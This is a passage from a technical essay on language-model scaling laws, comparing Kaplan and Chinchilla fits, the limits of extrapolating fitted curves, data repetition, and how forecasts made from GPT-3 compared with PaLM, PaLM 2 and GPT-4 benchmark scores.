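| Chinchilla | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |

Under all three fits, the 25-fold increase in parameters lowers the loss by about 0.04 nats. The comparison between the hypothetical model and Chinchilla depends much more on the fit. Chinchilla's loss is 0.025 nats lower under the printed formula but 0.005 nats higher under the corrected one, and the latter difference is smaller than the error in reading losses off the figure.

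The fits disagree widely on how large a model trained on only 300 billion tokens would have to be to match Chinchilla's loss. Under the printed formula no size is enough, because even an infinitely large model would still have a loss of 1.941. The unrounded constants give about 120 trillion parameters, and the corrected ones give 2.2 trillion. The size term is nearly flat at these sizes, so a tiny change in the target loss changes the required size greatly. I would therefore trust the fits on how little extra parameters reduce the loss, but not on how many parameters would make up for a given shortage of text.

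The 0.04-nat gain may be an overestimate. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs whose losses were up to 70% above those of other models with similar compute. They could not tell why the losses were so high, but all five runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and the hypothetical model has only 0.07.

### Why Kaplan's advice was different

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams both trained transformers on web text and fitted power laws, but Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows as C<sup>0.73</sup>, where C is training compute, while Hoffmann's found that it grows as C<sup>0.50</sup>. For a budget of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, Kaplan's law gives a best size of 4.68 billion parameters, and Hoffmann's first method gives 2.86 billion. Hoffmann's team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

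DeepMind's researchers attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how large the corrections to the parameters are. Developers usually lower it gradually during training, and the loss is lowest when the decline and the training end at roughly the same time. Kaplan and colleagues used a single schedule, timed for about 130 billion tokens, and read off the loss at earlier points. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there. This made training on little data look worse than it is. DeepMind's researchers thought that it had helped to skew Kaplan and colleagues' advice towards large models, but they did not test whether fixing the schedule would remove the disagreement.

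Two papers from 2024 did test it, and both found that the schedule matters little for this question.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) examines how the two teams counted parameters: Kaplan's count leaves out the embeddings, while Hoffmann's includes them. Embeddings make up half of the total in a model with about ten million non-embedding parameters, and Kaplan's smallest models were far smaller than that. As models grow, the embeddings' share shrinks, so the count without them rises faster than the total. This makes the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

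To test whether this was enough to explain the gap, Pearce and Song used Hoffmann's formula to simulate 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then analysed the runs as Kaplan would have, without the embeddings. The exponent was 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They also trained five real models, all with fewer than 5 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. When they changed the learning-rate schedule, the exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.49.

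Tomer Porian and colleagues ran a larger study, with over 900 training runs and models of up to 901 million parameters. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, they start from a copy of Kaplan's set-up and change one thing at a time. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages:

| Set-up | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, over the budgets tested |
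|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the final layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the schedule to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.

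The final layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Leaving this layer out understates the compute by about 10% for the larger models in the study and about 90% for the smallest. Pearce and Song found nearly the same problem. This omission accounts for the largest single drop in the table.

During warm-up, at the start of training, the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. For the smallest models, that is longer than the entire best training run, so they had to train for too long just to get past it. Small compute budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text and larger ones little more, which made the best model size appear to grow quickly with compute.

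DeepMind's explanation implied that matching the learning-rate schedule to each run would fix the discrepancy, but doing so moved the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57. In the last row, the learning rate does not decline at all, and the exponent still agrees with Hoffmann's. A declining rate lowers the loss but does not much change the best split between model size and training text.

The two 2024 papers weight the causes differently, partly because Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted 0.73, while Porian and colleagues tried to explain the raw 0.88. I find the second account more complete, since it rests on much larger experiments and reproduces both results. In both accounts, the faults all come from working with small models and fade as models grow. They were so misleading because they bent the lower end of Kaplan's curve, and extending it to GPT-3's size carried the error upwards.

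### Is 20 the right ratio?

The finding that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion has held up better than the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. DeepMind's researchers got exponents for model size of 0.50 on a different collection of web pages and 0.53 on computer code. Other researchers have found different ratios and disagree about why.

One possible reason is data quality. DeepSeek researchers reported in 2024 that better text favours larger models with fewer tokens per parameter. On OpenWebText2, which they considered higher quality, the best model size grew with compute as C<sup>0.58</sup>. But Porian and colleagues got an exponent of 0.52 on the same collection. They suspect that DeepSeek's models trained on the text more than once, since it holds only about 30 billion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025)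 also gives reason to doubt that quality has a strong effect. It compares several methods of selecting training text from two large collections of web pages. The best ratio was 10 to 12 tokens per parameter with every method, and it showed no clear trend as compute increased.

The training recipe is another reason. The developers of MiniCPM, a family of small models, found that their models did best with a higher ratio of training text to parameters than Chinchilla's, and they credited improvements in model design since 2022. Porian's models had most of those improvements, but their best ratio was still close to Chinchilla's.

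How a developer splits text into tokens has a clearer effect. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best ratio of training text to parameters stays nearly constant across tokenizers when measured in bytes, so it changes when measured in tokens. If 20 tokens per parameter is best for a tokenizer that averages four bytes per token, the best ratio is 80 bytes per parameter. For a tokenizer that averages five bytes per token, those 80 bytes are only 16 tokens.

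All of these ratios are estimates of how to get the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Developers who also care about the cost of running a model often train on far more tokens per parameter. According to *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the median dense model with 10 to 100 billion parameters was trained on 210 tokens per parameter.

### What 4.398 trillion parameters would need

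At 20 tokens per parameter, a dense model with 4.398 trillion parameters needs 88 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × 4.398 trillion × 88 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The model has 25 times GPT-3's parameters but needs roughly 7,400 times GPT-3's compute and 3,900 times Chinchilla's. When parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the parameter count.

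Other estimates of the best ratio change these numbers, though not the general scale:

| Basis | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens per parameter | 44 trillion | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Corrected formula | 66 trillion | 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 88 trillion | 2.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
| Hoffmann's first method | 94 trillion | 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> |
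| Hoffmann's second method | 124 trillion | 3.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> |

For the last two rows, I interpolated between the figures that Hoffmann and colleagues give for 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters. The largest model in their fit had 16 billion, so all of this is a long extrapolation. They noticed a slight bend in their data and warn that they may still be overestimating the best model size for large compute budgets.

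With 88 trillion tokens, the printed formula gives the model a loss of 1.76 and the corrected formula gives 1.85. These losses are 0.24 and 0.16 nats lower than GPT-3's, respectively. Training the same number of parameters on only as much text as GPT-3 had would lower the loss by 0.04 nats. Most of the predicted improvement therefore depends on finding the extra text.

The model would need about 37 times as much text as MassiveText, the collection of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia used to train Gopher and Chinchilla. MassiveText contains about 2.4 trillion tokens, calculated from the shares and number of passes that Hoffmann and colleagues list for each part.

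### Reading the same text again

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text more than once. Chinchilla's training went through its Wikipedia articles 3.4 times. But nearly all the runs behind Hoffmann's formula used each piece of text at most once, so D in the formula means fresh tokens, and a repeated token may lower the loss less than a fresh one.

The usual reference on repeating training data is *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises it as finding that a few passes over the same text lower the loss nearly as much as fresh text would, and that the returns fall off sharply after that.

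In the simplest version of this idea, each pass is worth a fixed fraction δ of the one before. The passes over n tokens are then worth n + δn + δ²n and so on, which never adds up to more than n / (1 − δ). If δ were 0.9, no amount of repetition could make a text worth more than ten times its length. MassiveText could be worth 88 trillion fresh tokens only if δ were above 0.97, and even then only after a very large number of passes.

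Under the simple formula, the loss levels off as the repeats lose their value, but later experiments in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) show the loss starting to rise with too many repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) accounts for this by adding an overfitting penalty to Hoffmann's formula. Repeated tokens still reduce the data term as fresh ones would, but they also increase the penalty, which grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats. The penalty is steeper for larger models and smaller datasets, so it is largest for the kind of model considered here.

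*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) summarizes the effect as z = (R − 1) × N / U, where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens. A higher z means a larger penalty for repeating text instead of using fresh text. For a model that trains on 20 tokens per parameter in total, U is 20N / R and z is R × (R − 1) / 20, so the penalty depends roughly on the square of the number of passes.

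With four passes, the model with 4.398 trillion parameters would need 22 trillion unique tokens, and z would be 0.6. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* found no overfitting after four passes, but even where its data was scarcest, it had 12.5 unique tokens per parameter, which gives a z of only 0.24. If the developer had only MassiveText, training would take 37 passes over it, and z would be close to 70.

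## How far beyond its data can a fitted curve be trusted?

Hoffmann's formula comes from models with at most 16 billion parameters, and 4.398 trillion is 275 times as many. Kaplan's size law requires an even larger extrapolation, since the largest model behind it had 1.5 billion. Whether a curve can be trusted that far depends on how precisely the training runs determine its constants and on whether loss keeps following a curve of that shape.

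### Errors in the exponent

An error in a power law's exponent matters more the further the curve is extrapolated. If the exponent is off by δ, the predicted loss is off by a factor of 10<sup>kδ</sup> after k orders of magnitude. The table starts from 2.30 nats at 1.5 billion parameters and compares Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 with 0.070, which Henighan and colleagues later found, and with 0.082, which is as far above Kaplan's value as 0.070 is below it.

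| Parameters | Orders of magnitude | Loss with 0.070 | Loss with 0.076 | Loss with 0.082 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 1 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.90 |
| 150 billion | 2 | 1.67 | 1.62 | 1.58 |
| 15 trillion | 4 | 1.21 | 1.14 | 1.08 |

An error of 0.006 in the exponent changes the predicted loss by about 1.4% after one order of magnitude, 2.8% after two and 5.6% after four. The same error has a much larger effect on estimates of how large a model must be to reach a given loss. Halving the loss takes 9,100 times as many parameters with an exponent of 0.076, 20,000 times as many with 0.070, and 4,700 times as many with 0.082.

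In a real fit, the line's height is uncertain too, and the data constrain the line best near the middle of their range. Kaplan's and Henighan's laws differ in both their constants and their exponents, so the two lines cross at about 220 billion parameters and are still only 0.03 nats apart at 15 trillion. Zhao and Ren (2026) also show in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that uncertainty grows with logarithmic distance from the data. Their example assumes the irreducible loss is known, and they note that having to estimate it adds uncertainty.

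With few models, a single result can strongly influence the forecast. Suppose someone fits a straight line by least squares, on logarithmic axes, to the losses of the eight models in the GPT-3 family. If the loss of the 175-billion-parameter model is 1% too high by chance, the fitted line rises by 0.6% at that size and by 1% at 4.398 trillion parameters. The other seven models do little to reduce the error because they are all much smaller.

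### With or without a floor

These calculations assume the power law is the right formula, but quite different formulas can fit the same results over a limited range. The table compares Kaplan's size law, which falls toward zero as N grows, with a formula made up for this example, 1 + 21.2 / N<sup>0.1325</sup>, which levels off at 1 nat.

| Parameters | No floor | Floor at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.83 | 2.85 |
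| 1 billion | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| 10 billion | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 100 billion | 1.67 | 1.74 |
| 1 trillion | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 10 trillion | 1.18 | 1.40 |

From 100 million to 10 billion parameters, the two formulas stay within 0.02 nats of each other, so a developer with models in that range would need very precise measurements to tell them apart. At 10 trillion parameters, the formulas differ by 0.22 nats.

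There is good evidence that adding a floor to a power law improves its extrapolations. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports how well several formulas predicted the loss of five language models when the amount of training text grew beyond the fitted range. The typical error of a pure power law was between 0.6% and 1.7%, and adding a floor made it 10 to 22 times smaller. These tests varied the amount of text, not the number of parameters, but they show that leaving out one constant can cause most of an extrapolation error.

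### Curves that bend

Test scores have a ceiling, so a score that rises with model size must eventually level off, often along an s-curve. A simple s-curve is K × N / (N + M), where N is the model size, K is the ceiling, and M is the size at which the score reaches half the ceiling. While N is far below M, the formula is close to (K / M) × N. We can therefore estimate the ratio K / M from the scores of small models, but not K or M separately.

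| Parameters | Ceiling 100%, midpoint 1 trillion | Ceiling 20%, midpoint 200 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 10 billion | 0.99% | 0.95% |
| 100 billion | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| 1 trillion | 50% | 17% |
| 10 trillion | 91% | 20% |

At 10 billion parameters, these curves both predict about ten correct answers on a test of 1,000 questions, so the test couldn't distinguish them. Extrapolated further, one predicts a model that answers most of the questions correctly, while the other predicts a model that fails the test.

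Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula for curves that change direction, which they call a broken neural scaling law. With one break it reads

y = a + b x<sup>−c<sub>0</sub></sup> × (1 + (x / d)<sup>1/f</sup>)<sup>−c<sub>1</sub>f</sup>

y is the loss or error rate, x is whatever grows (parameters, data or compute), and a is the limit that y approaches. Without the last factor, this is a power law with a floor. A break is a transition from one straight segment to another on logarithmic axes, and it happens around x = d. The exponent is c<sub>0</sub> well below d, where the last factor is close to 1, and c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub> well above d. If c<sub>0</sub> is 0.05 and c<sub>1</sub> is 0.25, a tenfold increase in x reduces y − a by 11% before the break and by 50% after it. The constant f sets how gradual the transition is, and each further break adds another such factor.

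The paper compares the broken law with four simpler formulas by fitting them all to smaller-scale results and predicting larger-scale ones. The broken law was the most accurate on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. No other formula was best on more than 14% of either set. Caballero and colleagues also report that, in one experiment, the broken law's predictions were accurate at scales over 100,000 times larger than any they had fitted.

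The formula's inventors produced these results, and they acknowledge that with enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve. In most of their tests, the break lies among or near the points used for fitting, so the formula extends a bend that has already begun to show. The gain is also smaller for loss than for test scores. On the five language models above, the broken law beat a power law with a floor on four, but its error was always at least about 0.6 times the power law's. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which proposes a competing method for predicting accuracy, found that broken laws and s-curves did progressively worse on harder tests and failed badly on new model architectures.

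Caballero and colleagues also tried their formula on GPT-3's published scores, fitting the seven smaller models and predicting the largest. It worked on the tasks they show, but they write that scores on many others vary so much between training runs that a good forecast would need considerably more than seven points. The formula has six constants even with only one break, so seven models leave little data to check the fit. With two breaks it has nine constants, which is more than the eight models in the family.

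### When a coming break is invisible

The paper's account of where the formula fails may be its most useful part for judging extrapolations. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples, but they could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples.

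To find out whether noise was to blame, they generated noise-free data from the fitted formula and tried again. They still needed points up to 415, about where the break occurs, so more runs at smaller sizes would not have helped.

The formula shows why a sharp break is harder to predict than a gradual one. Suppose c<sub>1</sub> is 0.4 and the break is sharp, with f at 0.1. At half the scale of the break, the last factor differs from 1 by only 0.004%, far too little to measure, so the curve still looks like a straight line. If the break is gradual, with f at 1, the difference is already 4% at a tenth of the scale and 15% at half. Caballero and colleagues conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

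Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the broken law to cover several inputs together, such as parameters, data, training steps and learning rate, and add terms for overfitting. They claim considerably better extrapolation than earlier formulas, including one example that reaches an order of magnitude beyond the data in several inputs at once. But the curve for any single input is still a broken law, so it cannot predict a sharp break beyond the data.

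### How the fitting changes the answer

Two researchers can also get different laws from the same formula if they choose different training runs or fit the curve differently. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling. Of these, 45 gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and only 19 provided analysis code. Most of the papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50. Only 13 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters.

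The survey then refitted three sets of runs: the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu's team had recovered, Porian's runs, and its own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. It changed one decision at a time and compared the recommended splits between model size and data.

| Decision | What happened |
|---|---|
| Which runs to include | Using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18 at large budgets; using only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22 |
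| Largest model | Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters shifted the best ratio considerably |
| Learning rate | Using one rate for every model size, instead of tuning it, changed the law dramatically |
| Starting values for the fit | On the Chinchilla data, starting from Hoffmann's published constants led back to nearly the same constants, although a wider search found a better fit |
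| Measure of fitting error | The laws differed less, but still recommended a wide range of sizes |
| Fitting algorithm | Many gave similar answers, and the exceptions followed no clear pattern |

The first row is the most worrying, because in both cases the answer fell on the side the researchers had sampled. Someone who believes that large models need little text, and so trains only large models on little text, may get a law that supports that belief. Li and colleagues also tried Kaplan's joint formula on their data, and it repeatedly implied that the best amount of training data was a single data point. They suspect this is partly because the 2020 paper left out so much about its procedure.

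Even a careful fit does not always determine the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for sets of constants that fit the same runs almost equally well but lead to different forecasts. On an artificial dataset, they found two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

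They could be sure of the 1% because their method searches the whole range of allowed constants. It divides the range into boxes, calculates the smallest fitting error possible in each, and discards any box that can't contain a better fit than the best found so far. It keeps dividing the remaining boxes until the lowest error is known to the required precision. The usual procedure starts from a grid of guesses, improves each one and keeps the best, but it can miss a better fit elsewhere.

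Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data and runs from Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they took the fit from the usual procedure and looked for others that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute, the fits' estimates of the compute needed for a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this difference comes from poor optimisation, since the usual fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. The full search required too much computation for these larger formulas, so the true range among equally good fits could be wider.

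### Forecasts that held

A 146-fold difference in compute can make little difference to the loss. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.06 nats. Training with 14 times the compute, at the same ratio of tokens to parameters, lowers the loss by 0.02 nats, and 146 times the compute lowers it by 0.04. Fits can therefore predict nearly the same loss but give very different estimates of the compute needed to reach it.

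This helps explain why forecasts of loss have often been accurate. Kaplan's compute law came within about 2% of GPT-3's loss. OpenAI later predicted GPT-4's loss from much smaller runs before training had finished. Li and colleagues found that most papers that tested their laws did so by training models up to a few orders of magnitude larger and checking that they followed the curve.

These successes depend on keeping the design and data the same and using training settings that suit each size. Even this may not be enough. Gopher missed the line through DeepMind's smaller models, the largest of which was about 40 times smaller than Gopher. Li and colleagues found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can safely cover. Forecasts of loss one or two orders of magnitude ahead have a decent record when they are based on many well-tuned runs. Forecasts of the size or compute needed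 to reach a particular loss have much less support, because a small error in the curve changes the answer so much.

### Why loss follows a power law

A good theory of why the power law appears might predict where it ends. Zhao and Ren describe two of the main explanations.

The first starts from the dimension of the data. An image has thousands of pixels, but realistic images vary in far fewer independent ways, so they occupy a lower-dimensional space called a manifold. Suppose a model divides this manifold into cells, with the number of cells proportional to N, and makes one simple approximation in each. If the manifold has d dimensions, the width of a cell shrinks as N<sup>−1/d</sup>. If the true function changes at a limited rate, the error within a cell shrinks at least that fast. The excess loss is at most proportional to the square of the error, so it falls at least as fast as N<sup>−2/d</sup>.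 High-dimensional data give a small exponent because halving the width of every cell takes 2<sup>d</sup> times as many cells.

This formula is an upper bound on the loss. If it were exact, Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would mean that text has about 26 dimensions, and Hoffmann's 0.34 would mean about 6. Most of the difference between these estimates comes from the floor in Hoffmann's formula. A test of the theory therefore depends on which formula is fitted, and that is a choice the theory might have settled.

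The second explanation is that models learn common facts and skills early and rare ones late. It assumes that the frequency of the r-th most common one falls as r<sup>−ζ</sup> and the loss from not knowing it falls as r<sup>−β</sup>. After D examples, a model has probably seen those up to about rank D<sup>1/ζ</sup>, and the total loss from the rest is proportional to D<sup>−(β−1)/ζ</sup>. If both exponents are 1.1, so that each skill matters in proportion to how often it comes up, the loss falls as D<sup>−0.09</sup>. That is close to the 0.095 in Kaplan's data law, although 1.1 is only an illustrative value. The calculation also assumes that a model learns each skill the first time it sees it.

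Different mechanisms can produce the same straight line, so the line alone is not enough to identify which one is at work. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining their cause.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* takes the more demanding approach of predicting the data exponent without training any models. It calculates the exponent as γ / 2β, where γ describes how quickly text becomes more predictable with more context, and β how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. Both are slopes fitted to measurements of text, so they have the problems described above. The main fit for one estimate of γ used only three points, so the paper had to add a fourth to get a meaningful error bar, and it warns that this error bar reflects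 the choice of fitting range.

None of these theories predicts how far the power law extends for language. Zhao and Ren describe it as the middle part of a longer curve, between an early stage where the model does little better than a constant guess and a late stage where it approaches the irreducible loss. In the account based on rare skills, the law ends when a model has encountered nearly all the skills, after which the remaining loss falls exponentially. Converting that point into a parameter count or a number of tokens requires knowing how many skills language contains.

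## What was projected from GPT-3, and how did the projections turn out?

The simplest way to project from GPT-3 is to plot a test score against parameter count, draw a straight line through the points and extend it. One such test is WinoGrande, which measures common sense. In one question, Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so he had less time to get ready for school, and the test-taker has to decide who "he" is. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%, while people score about 94%.

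Brown and colleagues give few-shot WinoGrande scores for all eight GPT-3 models. The least-squares line through them is

score = 58.6 + 9.04 × log<sub>10</sub>(N / 1 billion)

where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about nine points.

| Parameters | Score (%) | Straight line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 51.3 | 50.4 |
| 350 million | 52.6 | 54.5 |
| 760 million | 57.5 | 57.5 |
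| 1.3 billion | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 62.6 | 62.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 67.4 | 66.1 |
| 13 billion | 70.0 | 68.7 |
| 175 billion | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| 4.398 trillion | | 91.5 |
| 10 trillion | | 94.8 |

The line is within two points of every model's score, and it reaches the human score at about 8 trillion parameters. Gwern Branwen made a similar estimate in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by "eyeballing the graphs". He wrote that many benchmarks like WinoGrande would be beaten by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters.

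But the line can't be right at every size, because it gives scores above 100% beyond 38 trillion parameters and scores worse than guessing below about 110 million. It also depends on including GPT-3's own score in the fit. A line fitted to only the seven smaller models gives 80.8% for GPT-3, which is three points too high, and 98% at 10 trillion parameters.

Later models show a more serious problem. Gopher and Chinchilla took the test zero-shot, while PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in April 2022, took it few-shot. The table below therefore compares Gopher and Chinchilla with a line through GPT-3's zero-shot scores. That line rises by 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in size.

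| Model | Parameters | Straight line (%) | Actual score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (zero-shot) | 280 billion | 74.1 | 70.1 |
| Chinchilla (zero-shot) | 70 billion | 70.1 | 74.9 |
| PaLM (few-shot) | 540 billion | 83.3 | 85.1 |

The line puts Gopher four points ahead of Chinchilla, but Chinchilla scored almost five points higher. A graph of score against size doesn't show that Chinchilla was trained on much more text.

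PaLM scored only two points above what the line predicts for its size, but it trained on 780 billion tokens, 2.6 times as many as GPT-3. For the GPT-3 family, the same line also relates score to training compute. PaLM used about eight times GPT-3's compute, for which the line predicts 87%, two points more than PaLM scored.

### Finnveden's alternative to model size

Lukas Finnveden saw part of this problem in December 2020, before any of these later models existed. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he chose not to plot GPT-3's scores against model size because the small and large models had all been trained on 300 billion tokens. He judged that this was far more text than was efficient for the small models and barely enough for the largest. The small models therefore do disproportionately well compared with the largest one, so a line plotted against size would start too high and rise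 too slowly to describe larger models trained with the best balance of size and text.

He plotted the models' test scores against their loss on text they had not trained on. He then used the scaling laws to estimate the size, training text and compute a model would need to reach a lower loss. This approach assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is large and trained on little.

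To compare different tests, Finnveden put them on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − guessing score) / (maximum score − guessing score)

Finnveden rescaled each benchmark so that random guessing scores 0 and the maximum performance scores 1. For example, guessing gets 50% on WinoGrande, so if the maximum is 99%, GPT-3's 77.7% becomes (77.7 − 50) / (99 − 50), or 0.57. He chose the maximums partly by judgement. Where Brown and colleagues reported a human score, he set the maximum about 5% above it. He had no good data for translation, so he guessed a maximum of 55 on the BLEU scale, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

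He grouped the tests into 11 categories and weighted each category equally. OpenAI's average of 42 benchmarks weights each benchmark equally, and ten of them are arithmetic tests. GPT-3 is far better at arithmetic than the smaller models, so these ten tests make the average rise more steeply at the largest model size. Weighting the categories equally removes most of that extra steepness.

Scores in eight of the categories rose at similar rates, in fairly straight lines when plotted against the logarithm of the loss. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words, and ANLI, a set of questions about whether one statement follows from another. People wrote the ANLI questions to fool language models, and even the full GPT-3 scored only a little above chance on them.

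Finnveden fitted both straight lines and s-curves to the categories. He preferred the s-curves but warned that noisy points give little information about where an s-curve will bend until many of them lie beyond the bend. Most of GPT-3's points came before the bend.

### What the curves said in 2020

Finnveden used Kaplan's joint law for parameters and data to turn a loss into a model size. For any given loss, one combination of parameters and tokens takes the least compute. Across these combinations, the number of tokens grows as N<sup>0.74</sup>, where N is the number of parameters, so the compute grows as N<sup>1.74</sup>.

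Here are those combinations for three sizes, worked out from the constants in the joint law:

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 6 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,200 | 1.22 |
| 100 trillion | 34 trillion | 2.0 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 64,000 | 1.02 |
| 1,000 trillion | 186 trillion | 1.1 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 3.5 million | 0.86 |

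Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and more likely five or six. Under the joint law, five to six orders of magnitude corresponds to 130 to 480 trillion parameters, and the number approaches 10<sup>15</sup> (1,000 trillion) close to the top of the curves. He estimated that such a training run would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at the prices of the time, and he expected better hardware and software to lower this to $1–10 billion within five to ten years.

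He also guessed that developers could fairly easily adapt a model with those scores to jobs such as customer service, scheduling, looking up papers and writing routine code. He thought it would probably not be enough to automate most work or transform society.

Finnveden listed several weaknesses in his own forecast. Using a different set of constants from Kaplan's paper raises the compute estimates two- to fivefold. GPT-3 used about six times more compute than his method predicts it needed to reach its loss. The forecast also extends past the point, at around a trillion parameters, where Kaplan's scaling laws contradict each other.

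### The checks against PaLM, PaLM 2 and GPT-4

Finnveden compared his curves with new models twice, first in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022), which added PaLM to one of his graphs. PaLM's size alone doesn't explain its gains over GPT-3. *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Google's announcement of the model (Narang and Chowdhery, 2022), attributes the progress since GPT-3 to larger models, designs that use only some of their parameters at a time, and larger and more diverse training data.

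Chinchilla had appeared a few days earlier, and its scaling law made the horizontal axis out of date. Finnveden could not simply replace Kaplan's losses with DeepMind's, because the two teams had measured loss on different text, with different tokens. DeepMind's formula also has a minimum loss of 1.69 nats, while Finnveden's axis extended well below that.

In 2023 he rebuilt the graph around the reducible loss in DeepMind's formula, the part that more parameters and text can remove. For PaLM, he put the known size and number of tokens into the formula, which gives 0.23 nats. For the GPT-3 models, he started from each model's published loss, used Kaplan's laws to find the smallest size and amount of text that would have reached it, and put those two numbers into DeepMind's formula. He thought that using the small models' 300 billion tokens directly would make them look too good, because he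 doubted that OpenAI had chosen training settings that made full use of so much text.

The new axis predicted faster progress even before he added any new models, because DeepMind's law gets more out of the same compute.

Finnveden had to guess the training compute for PaLM 2 and GPT-4, because neither Google nor OpenAI had published the size of its model. For PaLM 2, he used leaked figures reported by CNBC, 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, which give 7.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Since the model might have been more or less efficient than that suggests, he tested a range from 3.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Google had published only one-shot scores for PaLM 2, so he refitted the curves to one-shot scores for GPT-3 and PaLM. PaLM 2's average was slightly above the trend at the low end of the compute range and slightly below it at the high end. That is consistent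 with the forecast, but it isn't a demanding test because the assumed compute varies nearly fourfold.

For GPT-4, he used Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, about 64 times GPT-3's compute, and assumed that OpenAI had split it between model size and training text as DeepMind recommends. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's scores on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he had been using. The table compares those scores with straight-line extrapolations of GPT-3's eight few-shot scores to GPT-4's estimated compute.

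| Test | GPT-3 | Straight line | GPT-4 | GPT-4 against Finnveden's curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science questions | 51.5 | 70 | 96.3 | Above |
| HellaSwag, everyday events | 79.3 | 112 | 95.3 | As expected |
| WinoGrande | 77.7 | 95 | 87.5 | Below |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 36.5 | 53 | 80.9 | Below |

The straight lines predict poorly on all four benchmarks. They are 26 to 28 points too low on ARC and DROP, almost eight points too high on WinoGrande, and give an impossible score on HellaSwag. Finnveden's curves level off, so they avoid impossible scores. They also predict a higher DROP score for GPT-4 than the straight line does, because he fitted them to PaLM's results as well, and PaLM had already scored about 70 on DROP.

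On average, GPT-4 was right on his trend. He had expected it to do a little better than its compute suggested, because OpenAI had improved its methods since GPT-3 and had fine-tuned the model. An average of four tests, with one result above the trend and two below, is weak evidence for a forecasting method, and even weaker evidence that the method can predict any one test.

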